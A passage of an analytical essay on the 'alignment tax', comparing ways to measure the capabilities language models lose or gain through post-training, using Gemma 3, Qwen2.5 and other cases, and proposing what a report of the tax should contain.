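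### Three accounts of one loss

Someone who thinks the losses contradict the hypothesis will treat them as destroyed capacity and measure the tax as the drop in score in a format-matched comparison. But a drop in score alone doesn't show that capacity was destroyed, because Zheng and colleagues restored most of what their model seemed to have forgotten.

If selection causes the losses, the tuned model can still give the lost answer, and the tax is the extra effort of getting it through more samples or a better prompt. Jan Leike's blog post *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* measures such a loss as the extra computing a model needs at the time of use to get back to its earlier score. A model that always needs the better of two answers to match that score has a tax of 100%. If post-training makes the name of the Boardwalk club 20 times rarer, a user needs about 20 times as many samples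 for the same chance of seeing it, which is a tax of 1,900%. On this view, the extra computing has to be weighed against the user's gains on questions that the tuned model now gets right at the first attempt.

Extra samples only help if there is a way to identify the right answer among them. A proof checker can do this for a proof. For the area of a lake, the usual substitute is to take the most frequent answer, but more samples only make the vote more likely to settle on the answer the model already gives most often. Where Gemma 3 27B now gives a wrong area most often, voting won't recover the right one, however many samples are taken.

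Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, propose a measure that suits the access account. For a budget of K attempts, they add up how far pass@k still has to rise at each smaller budget:

A(K) = Σ (pass@K − pass@k), for k from 1 to K − 1.

A(K) equals the average number of failed attempts before the first success, counting zero for tasks the model never solves within the budget. The tax is the base model's A(K) minus the tuned model's, so it is positive when post-training has made retries less useful.

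That isn't always a loss. If a base model solves a task half the time and the tuned model always solves it, A(2) is 0.25 for the base model and 0 for the tuned one, so the tax is positive even though the tuned model is better at every budget. Oh and colleagues also use a version that divides A(K) by (K − 1)(1 − pass@1) to account for the tuned model having fewer failures to recover from. In their idealised model, where training turns some tasks into certain successes or certain failures, this version gives a positive tax only if some tasks become certain failures.

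They applied it to 14 pairs of base and post-trained models on three multi-turn tool-use benchmarks. With 128 attempts, the tax was positive in 36 of 42 cases. But they gave the base models a helpful system prompt and a more lenient parser for tool calls. The tuned models used each benchmark's ordinary setup because they did worse with the extra help. The results are therefore a fair guide for choosing between the two models, but they don't isolate the effect of the weights.

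Under Vergara-Browne and colleagues' restated hypothesis, the natural unit for the alignment tax is added program length. It puts a longer prompt, an adapter and a table of missing answers on one scale. The paper's estimates for Olmo3 7B on GSM8K imply a tax of roughly minus 5 million bits. Program length ignores running time, which is what Leike counts.

### Splitting the Gemma 3 gap

Gemma 3 27B's measured drop in contest score depends on whether the system changes along with the weights. The tuned model in the chat system scored 0.116 lower than the base model in the completion system. Changing only the weights lowered the score by 0.085, to about 0.599 with the completion system.

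| Weights | Answering system | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Completion | 0.684 |
| Tuned | Completion | about 0.599 |
| Tuned | Chat | 0.568 |
| Base | Chat | not run |

So the weights account for almost three quarters of the gap. The remaining 0.031 can't be attributed to the chat format alone, because the two systems differed in many other ways. Khalil and Mourad gave each chat sample a different hint, such as to go around a country's borders clockwise. They forced the answers into a fixed data format and had the model judge each candidate with a yes or no. A statistical model fitted to the training questions then combined these signals and chose the set of answers with the highest expected score. The completion system mostly kept the answers that recurred.

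Some of those additions may have done harm. The yes-or-no check separated right from wrong candidates well for award winners (0.931 on a scale where 0.5 is chance) but did worse than chance for national borders (0.450). Switching systems also mattered less for two tuned models that had no base version in the contest: with completion prompts, Mistral Small 3.2 scored 0.002 higher and Qwen3 30B scored 0.017 higher. I wouldn't read the 0.031 as a general loss from chatting.

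The split also depends on which change comes first. Suppose the base weights would have scored 0.600 in the chat system (an invented figure). Changing the weights there would then lower the score by only 0.032, and changing the system would account for the other 0.084. The 0.085 is therefore the drop from switching to the tuned weights under completion prompts. Khalil and Mourad had designed those prompts around the base model, although they refitted the system's thresholds for the tuned one.

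On the destroyed-capacity account, the tax is 0.085. On the access account, asking differently recovered 0.031 of the loss, but even 64 to 256 samples per question did not recover the other 0.085. Retrieving the base model's facts also took repeated sampling. An earlier version of the completion system scored 0.622 with 8 samples per question and 0.660 with 64, though a better prompt for one relation contributed to the higher score.

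Nobody has measured the tax in program length. A drop of 0.085 on 475 test questions is equivalent to getting about 40 of them completely wrong, so a short table of 40 answers would close the gap, but only by memorising the test. A meaningful figure would need a program written by someone who hadn't seen the test questions.

### Answers lost and answers gained

The contest scores are also net figures, so gains on some questions can hide losses on others. Harmon and colleagues argue that this is the wrong way to count knowledge, because remembering one American president doesn't make up for forgetting another. They therefore count both the share of answers that go from right to wrong and the share that go from wrong to right, and call the second backward transfer. Their results below compare the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 at four sizes.

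| Model | Lost (%) | Gained (%) | Net (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.5 | 10.5 | +2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2 | 11.0 | +2.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.0 | 8.9 | +0.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 6.7 | 8.2 | +1.5 |

None of these models shows an alignment tax when gains are offset against losses, but each lost between 6.7% and 8.5% when losses are counted alone. The 14B model's result on liberal arts questions barely changed because it lost 5.3% and gained 5.6%. In mathematics it gained 17.8% and lost 6.2%, while in the group labelled general knowledge it lost 23.4% and gained 5.1%. That group includes object counting and reading comprehension, so the 23.4% isn't all forgotten facts.

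#### Correcting for guesses

Most of these questions are multiple choice, so a lucky guess before training can look like a fact forgotten afterwards. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among m options. With accuracy a, its lucky guesses then make up (1 − a)/(m − 1) of all questions. They estimate the share of right-to-wrong changes due to chance as

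(1 − a_before)/(m − 1) × (1 − a_after),

which is the share of lucky guesses before training times the share of wrong answers after it. The estimate for wrong-to-right changes comes out the same, so subtracting both leaves the net change as it was, unless a flow would drop below zero. The figures in the table already include this correction.

For example, suppose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70% and 10% of answers go from right to wrong. The correction is 0.2/3 × 0.3, or 2 percentage points, which leaves 8%. The paper gives about 6% for the same example, which doesn't follow from its formula.

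The correction is probably too small. A model that knows 73.3% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options would score 80%. If training doesn't change the model but it guesses afresh each time, it will get a question it doesn't know right and then wrong with probability 1/4 × 3/4, so about 5% of all questions will look forgotten. The formula removes only 1.3 of these 5 points because it uses the model's overall error rate of 20% instead of the 75% error rate on guessed questions. For the 14B model's liberal arts questions, fresh guesses could account for about 3 of the 5.3 points that remain after the correction.

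The count also misses some real losses, because a model that has forgotten a fact will still guess the right answer a quarter of the time. A simple control would be to test the base model twice and see how many answers change without any training.

Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, found the same pattern when they trained an existing 4-billion-parameter model further on medical questions. On four unrelated tests, 3.56% of answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right, a net gain of 0.05 points. They also report retention, the share of initially right answers that stay right. In one run with a smaller model, average accuracy on the unrelated tests fell by only 3 points, but retention was 82%, meaning that nearly a fifth of the initially right answers became wrong.

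The gross counts from Harmon's group don't show whether changes to the weights caused the losses, because the group prompted the base and tuned models differently. In a side test, the group gave base models the same prompts as tuned ones. Models that had trained further on code then appeared to forget much more, largely because they buried their answers in code. Khalil and Mourad matched the prompts but published only net scores. A good estimate of the tax would need matched prompts and separate counts of losses and gains.

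### Who pays

Most people who use a chatbot ask a question once and take the answer. They can't switch to the base model or draw 256 samples, and they usually couldn't tell which sample was right. A suppressed fact is therefore as unavailable to them as an erased one. If Gemma 3 now gives the wrong area for Vygozero, the person asking still gets a wrong answer, even though a researcher with a few GPUs might be able to recover the right one.

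The same person loses very little when a model stops finding proofs that it used to find in 2% of attempts, since they would hardly ever have seen one. They may gain a lot from better single answers. On WebShop, a simulated shopping task, Oh and colleagues found that the post-trained version of Gemma 4 31B solved 26% of tasks on every one of 128 attempts, while the base version solved none that consistently. But the share of tasks that the model failed every time also rose, from 12.4% to 44%, and a customer with one of those tasks can't fix the problem by asking again.

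A research team with open weights, plenty of compute and an automatic checker is in nearly the opposite position. It cares about pass@k at large k. On WebShop, the 31B base model overtook its post-trained version at about three attempts, while the 4B base model still hadn't done so at 128. The team can avoid any loss from post-training by using the base model. This choice makes sense only if failed attempts are harmless, which is true in a simulated shop but not when an agent is spending real money.

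Some losses fall on particular groups. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) distinguish what a model can do with an ideal prompt, what it does by default, and how reliably it carries out instructions. They took an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model that was already an assistant and trained it on legal material. Its score on a broad knowledge exam rose by 0.4%, but its performance across languages fell by 16.4%, a loss that a lawyer working only in English might never notice.

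Leike thinks even a 10% tax could be prohibitive for developers in a competitive market, where customers can easily move to a less aligned model that does better on the tasks they care about. A developer using AI for alignment research might accept a tax of 10 or even 100 times the computing cost, because the work isn't competing for customers. Leike also points out that alignment often makes models much more usable, which is a negative tax. For example, people preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 base model with worked examples in its prompt.

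Only the developer of a closed model can measure its alignment tax. Testing the effect of post-training requires comparing the model with its base model, and *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that no base model is available for models that people can reach only through a company's interface.

Easy recovery of a suppressed capability is good news when the model has lost facts, but it is a safety problem when the capability is dangerous. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using their measure to assess how much easier a released model makes an unsafe task. An ordinary user might never get the dangerous answer, while someone with the weights could recover it with a short program.

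### What a report of the tax should contain

Since these groups pay for different things, no single number will serve them all. A developer's report would need at least four measurements:

- **Pass@1 with the ordinary prompt**, which is closest to what most users get.
- **Pass@k at several stated values of k**, with the temperature and top-p. For facts, this should come with an estimate of how often random guesses would be right.
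- **A format-matched score**, with the answers lost and gained counted separately.
- **The cost of recovery**, meaning the cheapest intervention found that brings the tuned model back to a stated share of the base model's score.

Even when the prompt is matched, scoring that favours one style can make a change in format look like a lost capability. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026; not the Yuan who studied overtraining) describes preference training on a 4-billion-parameter model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. Partway through, the model's accuracy at extracting details from financial filings appeared to collapse to 61.6%. Most of the answers marked wrong differed only in form, such as "1" for "Item 1", and accuracy was 98.8% when the scorer accepted them.

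Scores should also be reported separately for each task, because an average can hide large differences. By the end of the same training, accuracy had fallen by 0.55 points at extracting details, 3.52 at writing tool calls and 30 at sorting requests into categories, an average of about 11 points. Yuan also decided in advance to conclude that there was no meaningful loss only if the confidence interval lay entirely within 5 points of zero. Tool calls did not meet that criterion, despite their small average loss. Without such a margin, a report of "no significant tax" may only mean that the test was too small to detect one.

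Gemma 3 27B is one of the best-studied cases of factual loss, and much of its report would still be blank.

| Measurement | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | not reported | not reported |
| Sample ceiling on areas, 8–12 samples | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Contest score, same completion system | 0.684 | about 0.599 |
| Answers lost and gained | – | not reported |
| Cost of recovery | – | not measured |

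The last row would help most in determining who has to bear the loss. If a few lines in the prompt brought the tuned model back to 0.684, anyone who runs it could add them to every question and remove the tax without users noticing. If recovery required retraining on other facts, someone with access to the weights would have to do it. If only a table of the missing answers worked, it would be easier to keep the base model and look up the facts there.
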